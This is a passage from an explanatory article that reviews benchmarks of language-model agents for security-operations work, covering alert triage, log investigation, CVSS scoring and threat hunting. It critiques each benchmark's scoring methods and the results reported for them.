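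Success at triage also did not carry over to whole investigations. The other part of SIABench has 229 questions about 25 incidents from training sites for security analysts. Jajodia and colleagues reworded questions that gave too much away. For instance, they ask whether there is any evidence of scanning and, if so, where it came from, rather than which address scanned the network. GPT-5 correctly answered an average of about 81% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only five of the 25 incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in eight, the most of any model. Both models failed most often because a later question depended on something they had got wrong earlier. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic cannot determine what the PDF does.

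*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, which gives the agent only the alert, whereas SIABench also supplies the evidence. The agent has to search four days of recorded activity for relevant evidence before dismissing the alert or escalating it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 relate to an attack. The researchers ran GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and all five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

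The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. Using a common method that alternates between reasoning and searching, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour. Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions worse. One self-checking method corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong. The simplest method, with at most three searches and no review, used the fewest tokens and had the highest F1 (0.74).

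Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system of four agents. One plans the searches and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Using the same model, GPT-4.1, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, which implies about a dozen false alarms among the 1,022 benign ones. Its miss and false alarm rates are close to those of the imaginary model above, so if one alert in 10,000 were an attack, about 99% of AIDA's escalations would be false.

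Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this test and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts without a false alarm, which beats AIDA. The agents had no way of knowing this, but the scores depend almost entirely on how a system treats an outsider probing a website. Many SOCs would class such probing as an attempt unless it succeeded. Errors made on these same alerts also guided AIDA's design, so the improvement may be smaller on other alerts.

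### AuditBench

To triage a network alert, an analyst often has to read the affected machine's own logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this task with AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios from Linux and Windows machines. The logs list individual actions, such as a program opening a file or contacting an address.

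The researchers recorded 25 of the scenarios on virtual machines, where they ran known attack techniques or did ordinary things such as programming, reading email and playing Sudoku. They took the other 26 from OpTC, a public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. Fifteen scenarios are entirely benign, and five of those contain activity that a recent attack detector had wrongly flagged.

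AuditBench has four tasks:

- Triage: decide whether the logged activity is an attack.
- Lateral movement: find connections that could give the attacker control of another machine.
- Persistence: find changes that would let the attacker back in later, such as a new account.
- Exfiltration: find the user's files that left the machine, and when.

The models have no tools. Anand and colleagues cut each log into chunks, usually of 400 lines, give the model one chunk at a time and combine the answers. The table shows combined results for both sets of scenarios, with the logs in a condensed format. Each cell gives the number of attacks found, then the number of false alarms.

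| Model | Triage | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10; 15 | 2 of 24; 3 | 5 of 9; 3 | 7 of 7; 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10; 12 | 5 of 24; 12 | 7 of 9; 8 | 5 of 7; 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10; 134 | 11 of 24; 45 | 8 of 9; 42 | 7 of 7; 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10; 133 | 12 of 24; 41 | 7 of 9; 25 | 7 of 7; 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10; 24 | 5 of 24; 19 | 4 of 9; 18 | 3 of 7; 5 |

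In triage, the two Gemini models raised false alarms on about 80% of the 166 benign chunks. GPT-5 did so on 9%, which is still nine times the rate in the base-rate example. The perfect detection scores are less impressive than they look, because an attack counts as found if the model flags any chunk of its log, including a harmless one. Nine of the ten attack logs fill at least three chunks, so a model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would be credited with finding each of those nine attacks more than 99% of the time.

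For the other tasks, the paper divides false alarms by the number of log lines, which makes the rates look tiny. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on lateral movement is below 0.1%, yet an analyst would have to read 45 false findings to get 11 true ones. Lateral movement was the hardest task, and no model found more than half of the cases. GPT-5 did very well on exfiltration, which is encouraging but weak evidence because there were only seven attacks. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models.

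#### Model size, log format and prompt

Larger models did not reliably do better. On the condensed logs, the best of the three smaller models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) matched or beat the better of the two larger ones in six of eight comparisons of F1. This comparison slightly favours the smaller models, since it sets the best of three scores against the best of two. One missed attack can also change a result considerably when a task has five attacks or fewer. On raw logs, a larger model came first on three of the four tasks.

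The condensed format turns the log into a list of links, each naming a program, an action and the thing acted on. It reduced one Windows log from almost 1.8 million lines to about 3,200. Llama 4 Maverick did better with condensed logs on all four tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw ones. On persistence, Gemini's F1 was 0.47 with condensed logs and 1.00 with raw ones. The comparison leaves out all Windows scenarios, because raw Windows logs are too long to be practical, and includes only one lateral movement attack.

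Changing the prompt had large effects too. In the second version, the researchers described attackers' behaviour in more detail and told the models to ignore some common harmless activity. GPT-5 mini's F1 on exfiltration rose from 0.12 to 0.62, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. On triage, Llama 4 Maverick improved from 0.17 to 0.45 while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.22 to 0.13, which reversed their ranking. The researchers had refined the second prompt by studying false alarms from some of the test scenarios, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new logs.

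The results also depend on which ratings an analyst treats as alarms. The models rate suspicion as low, medium or high, and the main results count only "high". Counting "medium" as well raised GPT-5's false-alarm rate on triage by 28 percentage points without catching more attacks, since GPT-5 had already found all ten. Anand and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank models without trying different set-ups for each one.

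#### Convincing explanations

The models also had to explain their findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as a model judge (a language model that grades other models' answers), comparing each explanation with a description of the real attack and scoring it from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.8 for triage, 4.2 for exfiltration, 4.4 for persistence and 4.6 for lateral movement. Two of the researchers checked 30 explanations by hand, and the judge was within one point of their agreed rating 93% of the time, though a one-point margin is lenient on a five-point scale.

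These scores cover only attacks that the models had correctly found. An analyst doesn't know which findings are correct, and the explanations for false alarms can be just as detailed. Anand and colleagues studied 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on suspicious-looking names. One of these involved a scheduled task called "clear_logs" that ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat, which several models interpreted as an attacker destroying evidence. DARPA's records label the activity as benign, and an administrator who knew the script could have quickly recognized it as harmless.

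Most errors were not shared this way. On the condensed logs, 350 false alarms each came from only one or two models. A team could remove many of them by requiring several models to agree, though it would probably also miss some real attacks.

### How severe the flaw is

When an attack exploits a software flaw, defenders usually rate the flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the ten-point scale used in CTIBench's severity task. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS.

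The base score in version 3.1 depends on eight fields. Four describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw: where the attack can come from (*AV*), how complex it is (*AC*), what privileges the attacker needs beforehand (*PR*), and whether a user has to do something (*UI*). Three describe the harm to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). The last, scope, records whether the harm can spread beyond the system responsible for the flawed component. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives each answer a numerical weight. The equations below, from *CVSS v3.1 Equations* by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), apply when the harm does not spread:

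$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. (A flaw with no impact scores zero.)

Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit, without an account or a user's help, to gain complete control. The four exploitability weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and each kind of harm has a weight of 0.56. This gives an impact of 5.87, an exploitability of 3.89 and a score of 9.8. Now suppose the flaw is in an administrators' login page, and a model wrongly concludes that the attacker must already be an administrator. The weight for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.27:

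| Reading of the flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| Privileges required misread as high | 5.87 | 1.23 | 7.2 |
| Harm to availability misread as none | 5.18 | 3.89 | 9.1 |

One wrong field out of eight can lower the score by 2.6 points and move the flaw from "critical" to "high". The worst possible misreading of the harm to availability lowers it by only 0.7. CTIBench reports the average error in points, which therefore does not show how often a model misreads a description. Grading the eight fields separately would be more informative.

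Official CVSS scores are based on expert judgement rather than measurements of harm, because no ground truth has been available to the experts who maintain the equations (NIST, 2022). A model that does well at assigning these scores has learned to apply the scale as those experts would.

### How urgent the incident is

Even a perfectly accurate CVSS score isn't enough to rank incidents. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* states that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A flaw gets the same score wherever it occurs, regardless of what the affected machine does or whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

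CVSS has optional environmental fields that an organisation can use to adjust a score to its own circumstances. Benchmark builders cannot get values for these fields from the NVD, which publishes assessments only for the base fields, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics* page.

The adjustment is also limited. Suppose the server with the canteen menus has the 9.8 flaw and the one with the contracts has a 7.2 flaw. If the company marks confidentiality, integrity and availability as unimportant for the menus and highly important for the contracts, the first score drops to 8.0 and the second stays at 7.2, because the formula caps the impact. The menu server therefore still comes first. The company could change other fields, for instance if a firewall shields the menu server, but no field records whether an attacker is copying the contracts at that moment.

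The Monday intrusion would not appear in such a ranking because it exploited no software flaw. To see that this incident should come first, the analyst needs to know that the account belongs to an administrator, that it has reached the file server and that the server holds contracts.

SIABench, ALERT-BENCH and AuditBench present one alert or log at a time, so none of them tests whether a model can make this comparison. A test could ask the model to rank several incidents, given a list of what each machine is for, then swap the purposes of two machines and check whether the ranking changes as it should. The test would also need to penalise false urgency, since a team that acts too early on a suspicion may shut down a healthy server.

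## Answering questions by following evidence through logs

Once the analyst accepts the spreadsheet alert as real, she has narrower questions to answer, such as which account the attacker used next or which outside address received the contracts. The answers are usually in a different log from the one where she starts. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, ICML 2026) is a test built from questions of this kind. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which released the test in 2025. The agent receives a question and a database of logs, and looks for the answer by querying the logs in SQL, the standard language for searching databases.

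### Eight staged attacks

The logs come from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. It has its own tenant in Azure (one customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud), with user accounts, mailboxes, computers and working security monitors. The researchers staged eight attacks there amid simulated harmless activity. Each attack copies a real one, such as a 2021 ransomware campaign. The attacks lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days.

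The database has 57 tables from Microsoft Sentinel, a product that collects and searches security logs, and from related services. One table lists sign-ins, for example, and another lists the programs that ran on each machine. By default, the agent gets only the logs from the period of one attack, an average of 365,000 rows.

Most tables are raw logs. A few are alert tables, which list each alert with the entities involved, such as accounts, machines, addresses and files. All the questions come from the alert tables.

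### From two alerts to a question

For each attack, the researchers turn the alert tables into a graph whose points are alerts and entities. Each link joins an alert to an entity mentioned in its record, so two alerts connect only through a shared entity. An investigation is then a path through the graph, from an alert to one of its entities, on to another alert that mentions the same entity, and so on.

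Suppose the detection software had raised two more alerts during the Monday intrusion, one for the password theft and one for the copying of the contracts. The graph would contain these links:

| Alert | Entities it mentions |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet started a script | Clerk's account, invoice.xlsm, workstation |
| Program read passwords from memory | Workstation, administrator's account |
| Unusual number of files copied | Administrator's account, file server, outside address 203.0.113.40 |

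To make a question, the benchmark's software picks a starting alert and an ending alert, here the top and bottom rows. It then looks for the entities of each alert that are farthest from the other one. The clerk's account and the spreadsheet are five links from the file-copying alert, while the workstation is only three links away. The account and the spreadsheet therefore go into the question as context, and the agent has to find the workstation for itself. At the other end, the file server and the outside address are equally far from the starting alert, so the software picks one at random. If it picks the address, a language model might write this question:

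> On Monday, invoice.xlsm started a script under the clerk's account. In the same incident, someone copied an unusual number of files. Which outside address received them?

The shortest path to the answer has five links, from the spreadsheet alert through the workstation, the password alert, the administrator's account and the file-copying alert to the address. A language model also writes a step-by-step solution from this path, but the agent may take any other route.

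This method can produce 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set. Wu and colleagues first had a model read an entire incident and write questions about it. Those questions were generic, and some had no definite answer or were about things not in the database. With the graph, anyone can trace an answer back to particular records.

Most of the paths are short, though. In 413 of the 589 questions, the path has three links and goes from one alert to another through a single shared entity. Another 46 questions have a path with one link, and only 32 have a path with more than five.

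The method also limits which questions the test can include, because every answer has to be an entity that appears in an alert. In the original version of the Monday intrusion, no alert fired for the file server, so it could not have been the answer to any question.

### Credit for part of the path

A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, the grader checks whether it contains results from earlier steps of the written solution. For a solution with *n* steps, the reward is

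$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} 0.4^{\,n-i}\, c_i$$

where *c* is 1 if the submitted answer contains the result of step *i*, and 0 if it does not. The step just before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on back along the path.

The solution to the invented question would have three steps: the workstation, the administrator's account and the outside address.

| What the agent submits | Reward |
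|---|---|
| The right address | 1 |
| A wrong address, the administrator's account and the workstation | 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56 |
| A wrong address and the administrator's account | 0.4 |
| A wrong address and the workstation | 0.16 |
| A wrong address alone | 0 |

The benchmark scores only the submitted answer, so an agent that found the administrator's account and saw its importance but submitted only a wrong address would score zero. Microsoft (2025) therefore overstates what the benchmark rewards when it says that each investigative action is rewarded.

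Partial credit seems to have little effect on the average reward. On the smallest incident, which has 11 questions, 17 of the 19 models have an average that matches a whole number of correct answers (0.727, for instance, is 8/11). The other two each received an extra 0.4 points in total, presumably for one partly correct answer. If the other incidents are similar, the average reward is close to the share of questions answered correctly.

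### What the models scored

Each agent could take up to 25 turns, where a turn is one query or the final answer. The table gives the average reward for selected models, first over all eight attacks and then on the attacks where the best score was highest and lowest.

| Model | All attacks | Email account takeover | Hands-on intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.825 | 0.491 |
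| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.582 | 0.779 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 | 0.632 | 0.481 |
| o3 | 0.456 | 0.632 | 0.443 |
| o4-mini | 0.368 | 0.568 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 | 0.474 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 | 0.491 | 0.273 |
| Phi-4 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

The gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. The differences lower in the ranking are large, and newer models generally did better. The email attack lasted 17 minutes and the hands-on intrusion almost eight hours, which may partly explain why the email attack was so much easier to investigate.

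All of these models are at least a year old. Scores for newer models will need to be interpreted with some care, because the questions have been public since 2025. Wu and colleagues argue that no model is likely to have seen them in training, but that argument gets weaker with every new model.

#### Reasoning and repeated attempts

In Microsoft's October 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 56.2% when set to reason at length and, as SC Media reported, 37.5% at the low setting. Deason and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on CyberSOCEval, where the prompt already contains the evidence, than it does in mathematics. Reasoning may help more when an agent has to decide where to look next, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

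GPT-5 did about as well in one attempt at each question as GPT-4o did with the best prompting techniques, which reached 56.3%. GPT-4o had up to three attempts, and the software used the answer key, which an analyst would not have, to decide whether it needed another. Microsoft's remark that new models come close to the best prompting techniques but do not surpass them therefore undersells GPT-5.

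#### Number of turns

More turns helped a great deal at first, with most of the improvement coming by the fifteenth turn. With a limit of five turns, o4-mini averaged about 0.07, and with 25 it reached 0.37. GPT-4o started from about the same level but reached only 0.3. A low limit hurts partly because the agent has to spend its early turns learning what the tables contain, and it scores zero if it has not submitted an answer when the turns run out.

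#### Path length

The results do not fully match the expectation that longer paths are harder. The averages below cover many models and are lower than the main results would suggest, presumably because the researchers calculated them before adding the strongest models. The last column assumes that the solution has one step for each entity on the path.

| Links in the path | Questions | Average reward | Most a wrong answer can earn |
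|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.347 | 0 |
| 3 | 413 | 0.249 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 98 | 0.237 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 31 | 0.328 | 0.62 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the longest paths may have shortcuts through the raw logs that the graph does not include. They also point out that 31 questions are not many.

The scoring may contribute too, since a wrong answer can score higher on a longer path. Path length also varies by attack. Four of the eight attacks have no path longer than three links, while nine of the 31 seven-link questions come from a single password-stealing attack on which every model beat its own average. Isolating the effect of path length would require comparing short and long paths within the same attack.

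### How the agents failed

The main difficulty was writing queries that worked. The database has about 1,700 columns, and the agents had to discover its layout as they went, without a description. Models with a larger share of successful queries tended to earn a higher average reward (a correlation of 0.86). Stronger models are probably better at both SQL and investigation, so the correlation does not prove that bad queries caused the wrong answers.

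Some models also answered too readily. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano submitted answers more often than stronger models but were usually wrong, while o4-mini did well with a fairly low submission rate. The reward encourages agents to guess when unsure, because a wrong answer scores at least as high as no answer. In a real investigation, however, a confident wrong answer can send the team to the wrong machine.

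A run by GPT-4o that the paper prints in full shows a different weakness. The question described a suspicious sign-in and asked which account was involved in a suspicious inbox rule, an automatic instruction for handling incoming mail that attackers can use to hide messages from the mailbox's owner. GPT-4o first searched the sign-in table by a column called Timestamp, which does not exist. It looked up the right name and searched for the exact second of the sign-in, but found nothing. Then it widened the search to the whole day and found the user. It worked through two email tables to an alert, read an account's security identifier (SID) from the alert's record, and submitted the SID, which was the correct answer.

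But that alert was about a click on a malicious link. GPT-4o never found a record of the inbox rule, and it settled on the SID because it appeared several times. Wu and colleagues present the run as a longer but workable route to the answer. The answer was correct, but GPT-4o lacked the evidence to support it, and an analyst who wanted to disable the account would still have to find the rule. *DiagChain* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reconstructing attacks, notes that even the newer interactive tests mainly score an agent's final submission.

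The grading is also lenient in that GPT-4o, the judge, is allowed to accept an answer that names two addresses or accounts if one of them is right. The researchers chose this rule after security experts told them that a shortlist of two is still useful. That is reasonable for an analyst who will check both, but a system that disabled both accounts automatically would lock out an innocent user. The researchers checked 163 of GPT-4o's verdicts and found no mistakes, so it seems to apply the rules reliably.

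### Alert tables and raw logs

Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with some tables removed and a limit of 15 turns. They tried this both on the logs from each attack and on the full 44 days of logs.

| Tables available | Logs from one attack | Full 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alert tables and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alert tables only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did far better without access to the raw logs. Since the questions and answers come from the alert tables, the raw logs mostly distracted it. A good part of the standard score therefore depends on whether the agent looks in the alert tables and can connect them to one another.

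That is a real skill, and analysts often start from existing alerts. But it is easier than working out what an attacker did from ordinary records of sign-ins and programs, which the Monday analyst would have to do to find the file server. The version with only raw logs is closer to that task, although some of its questions may be unanswerable because the raw logs may not contain every entity that appears in an alert. We would learn more about current models' ability to investigate by testing them on this version than from another score on the standard one.

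The alerts and tables are also Microsoft's own, so a model that has learned the layout of Sentinel has an advantage that might disappear with another company's logs. Microsoft uses the benchmark to improve its security products and in-house models, so a high score for one of those products would be weaker evidence of general ability.

### Sec-ACE and the AI Cyber Index

Two tests from late 2026 cover current models. One is *Sec-ACE*, an open benchmark that Cisco released on 2 December (Yang and Karbasi, 2026). It has 1,294 challenges in attack, defence and software repair. Most are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent breaks into something to retrieve a hidden string. Only 37 are investigations, but these contain 325 scored questions.

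In an investigation, the agent works in an isolated workspace with a command line and file tools. It chooses what to examine and submits answers, which the software checks against a key. According to *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, the agents examine records from Windows and Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers), reconstruct what attackers did and analyse phishing campaigns.

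Claude Opus 5.5 came first of the 28 models on the investigations, with 76.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber led both kinds of attack task, so skill at breaking in does not guarantee first place in defence. Some models have no attack scores because their providers block such tasks. The results date from 10 November, according to 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

Antipov reports that the best score by any model on questions about hunting for threats in Windows records was 64.3%. Even with a question to guide them, the strongest models got more than a third of these answers wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore scored below its 76.6% average on these questions and must have scored above it on the rest.

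Small differences between models on this leaderboard are weak evidence that one model is better than another. If the 325 questions were independent, a score of 76.6% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. But each scenario has almost nine questions on average, all based on the same evidence, so a model that misreads one scenario may get several answers wrong. In the extreme case, where a model answered either all or none of each scenario's questions correctly, the margin would be about 14 points.

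The scores of 0.606 on ExCyTIn-Bench and 76.6% on Sec-ACE can't be compared to measure a year's progress, because the two tests use different records, tools and grading. Either score might be harder to reach than the other. Running Opus 5.5 on ExCyTIn-Bench with the same limit on turns would give a fairer measure of progress.

The security company GreyNoise launched its AI Cyber Index on 12 November 2026. The index covers more models than Sec-ACE (46) but has fewer problems (145). Two of its three tasks, Network Detections and File Detections, are about writing rules to detect malicious traffic or files. The third, Attack Forensics, is about investigation.

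The models return a detection rule or a list of evidence, which the software checks against recorded attack data that GreyNoise has labelled. In principle, a list is better to grade than a single account or address, because the grader can count both the evidence the model missed and the harmless records it included. GreyNoise collects its data by watching how attackers find and break into systems that face the internet, so the index is most relevant to that kind of attack and less relevant to an intrusion like Monday's, which began with an email. The index's combined results also reflect skill at writing detection rules as much as skill at investigating, so the separate Attack Forensics scores are more useful to a SOC that wants help with investigations.

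### What a question gives away

In the inbox-rule example, GPT-4o had a lot of information before its first query: an incident had taken place, one sign-in, identified by its address and its time to the second, was suspicious, and the attacker's activity included an inbox rule. It was also told that the answer was a SID, so it could ignore most columns and stop once it found a plausible value.

Using all 44 days of logs instead of those from one attack increases the average database from 365,000 rows to 14.3 million, about 39 times as many, but GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.260 to 0.248. Wu and colleagues say the drop was small because the questions include times, which let an agent skip almost everything outside the right period.

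The form of the answer also makes guessing easier. An attack may involve only a handful of accounts, and the alert tables may mention some of them repeatedly. A program that always submitted the most frequent value of the right type might get a fair number of questions right without investigating anything. Its score would be a useful baseline and would take very little computation to obtain.

Every question in ExCyTIn-Bench also assumes an attack and has an answer, so an agent cannot fail by treating harmless activity as malicious. Tsegai and colleagues contrast this with their own ALERT-BENCH, in which the agent has to decide whether an alert deserves attention. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the agent raw Windows logs with no question or hint.

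Researchers could measure how much the clues help by asking each question several times, with fewer clues each time. They could leave out the time, then the mention of the inbox rule, and finally ask only what else the attacker did. A model whose score fell sharply as the clues were removed would be good at looking things up but poor at finding its own leads.

Analysts ask questions like those in ExCyTIn-Bench, usually when they already know the outline of an attack and need a detail. The scores are fairly direct evidence of how well a model could answer such questions for an analyst who is leading the investigation. On Monday, the model could look for the address that received the contracts, but only after the analyst had realised that someone was copying them.

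## Hunting for an attack without a starting clue

A threat hunter starts with the logs and perhaps a general worry, and has to come up with the questions herself. She doesn't yet know that someone copied the contracts, so she can't start by asking which outside address received them.

A threat hunter starts with a hypothesis, such as a stolen password, and queries the logs to check it. Suppose she searches for accounts that used the file server for the first time this month and finds nine. Eight belong to new employees and one belongs to an administrator. To judge whether the administrator's sign-in is suspicious, she has to look through weeks of ordinary records to learn which servers he usually manages and where he signs in from. She also has to decide when to stop, because if a query returns nothing, there may have been no attack, or she may have guessed the wrong kind.

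Jacobs (2026) points out in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* that attackers can tell more easily than defenders when they are done. An attacker who gains full control of a machine knows the attempt worked, but a defender does not know how many malicious events there are to find.

### The Cyber Defense Benchmark

Chona and colleagues built the Cyber Defense Benchmark to test this kind of search. They took 106 attack procedures from the OTRF Security Datasets, a collection of logs recorded during attacks. A simulator turns these recordings into campaigns of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records each. The evaluation uses 26 campaigns that together cover 105 of the procedures.

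A model may have seen the original recordings in training, including the times and machine names. The simulator therefore shifts the event times and renames the entities, giving machines random names and internet addresses. The renaming has to be consistent, because nobody could follow the attacker across records if the clerk's workstation were WS-0417 in the sign-in records but WS-0932 in the firewall records. These changes stop a model from reciting a memorised timestamp, but it might still recognise an unusual command from the original attack.

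The agent searches the records in SQL and submits the exact timestamp of each event it considers malicious. Every correct timestamp counts as a flag, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle. The agent gets no guiding questions. It does get a threat briefing and a limit of 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA, which runs security conferences in the Middle East and Africa. The records always contain an attack, as they do in ExCyTIn-Bench.

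### What the models found

In April 2026, Chona and colleagues reported results for five models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model needed at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which the researchers consider the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) did not reach it on any.

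Later that month, the company behind the benchmark, Simbian, published results for eleven models, and again none passed. Black Hat MEA gives some of the figures:

| Model | Malicious events found | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | $0.19 |

According to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, the eleven models included the newer Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 still came first. Current models might do much better.

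Some agents stopped too early. Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2% and often ended the hunt because they judged it complete. Some models still had queries left when they stopped making progress. A better agent framework might help, for example by making the agent list any unchecked tactics before it can stop.

### Few events but many tactics

Opus 4.6 found only 3.8% of the events but at least half of what it was looking for on five tactics. These results seem contradictory, but there are two ways this could happen.

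One possibility is that the malicious events are spread very unevenly across tactics. A script that searches 500 files for passwords might leave 500 records, while creating a new account might leave only one or two. If recall counts events and each event belongs to one tactic, the five tactics that Opus 4.6 passed can contain at most 7.6% of all malicious events, because finding half of those would account for its entire 3.8% recall. The other eight tactics would contain more than 92% of the events, and Opus 4.6 would have found almost none of them.

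Recall on a tactic may instead count something larger than an event, such as a whole attack procedure. By that measure, a model that flags eight of the 200 events recorded during a password theft has detected the theft, even though it found only 4% of the events.

The results for eleven models make the second explanation more likely. Opus 4.6 averaged 46% across the 13 tactics, and its best score was 63%, on Resource Development (preparing accounts, servers or tools for an attack). To average 46%, it could have scored close to zero on at most about three tactics. So if these were percentages of malicious events found, the great majority of those events would have to fall under a few tactics on which it found almost nothing.

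The 50% pass mark applies to each tactic separately, and Opus 4.6 scored only 25% on Collection (gathering the data to be stolen). MSSP Alert's comparison of the 46% with the pass mark can therefore make the model look closer to passing than it was.

A hunter doesn't need to find every event, because one convincing record of a password theft is enough to start an investigation and 199 more add little. Yet an agent that reported one good example of each step, as an analyst might in a written summary, could score close to zero on event recall. Measuring recall on affected machines and accounts would be more useful, because the team needs to know all of them to remove the attacker.

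Both percentages measure recall, so neither takes false alarms into account.

### Ground truth from detection rules

The ground truth comes from Sigma rules. Sigma is an open format for detection rules, which software can translate into the query languages of different security products. A rule for the start of the Monday intrusion might look like this:

```
title: Excel starts PowerShell
logsource:
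  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    ParentImage|endswith: '\excel.exe'
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
  condition: selection
```

The rule matches any record of Excel launching PowerShell. Labelling events this way is fast and gives the same result every time, which is useful when each campaign has around 100,000 records.

But the rules can miss malicious events, such as the attacker's sign-in to the file server on Monday. An agent that flagged this sign-in would receive no credit, even though it was the most important event of the day.

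Rules can also overcount. The data include the Windows Security log and records from Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity in more detail, and both can record the start of the same program. A broad rule might also match an administrator's harmless script.

The benchmark uses Sigma rules as its ground truth, so it measures how well a model can work out for itself which events published rules would flag. A simple program that ran the same rules would score 100%. Failing at this is a bad sign for a model, because events that match known rules should be among the easier ones to recognise. But the point of a hunt is to find attacks that a SOC's existing rules have missed, and a high score would not show that a model can do this.

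Anand and colleagues verified the labels in AuditBench by hand. This makes the labels more trustworthy but takes much more work, which helps explain why AuditBench has only 51 scenarios, most with at most one labelled attack event.

Simbian has a commercial interest in the result. It sells an automated SOC platform, and its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the benchmark's three authors. The tests gave each model only a simple loop of reasoning and querying. Simbian argues that models need a sophisticated agent framework around them, like the one it sells. The company says it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' networks using some of these techniques. That number can't be compared with the benchmark scores, because real attacks are so rare that a system could miss most of them and still have high accuracy. Running Simbian's product on the same 26 campaigns would be a much better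 test of its argument. The full benchmark is available on request, so other researchers could check the results.

### How much a single alert helps

Models do much better when they have some guidance. On Sec-ACE's guided questions about hunting in Windows records, for example, the best score was 64.3%. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less guidance. They received a short alert with very little detail, such as the address of an employee who had received a suspicious email, and had to work out the full extent of the attack.

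Researchers at Legion Security wrote 74 attack scenarios and inserted them into the simulated logs of two companies. The smaller company has more than 300 employees and 600,000 logged events, and the larger has over two million. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 with five ways of organising the agent's work and up to 20 calls to the model. Its searches returned 89–97% of the attack events.

This is far above the few percent in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, but the alert is only one of several differences. LEGION counts an event as found if it comes up during the investigation, even if the agent never reports it, while the Cyber Defense Benchmark requires the agent to submit the event's exact time. GPT-5.5 is also newer than GPT-5, and LEGION's logs are simulated.

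Judging what is normal was harder for the agents than finding events. The simulator adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, including sign-ins by travelling employees, late-night sessions, bulk file operations and clusters of failed sign-ins. The agents' reports included 82–88% of the real indicators, but only 61–72% of the indicators they reported were real. A team that automatically blocked every reported indicator would cut off many legitimate addresses and websites. Tripling the harmless activity lowered one agent's precision only slightly, from 69% to 67%, so most of its mistakes probably had another cause.

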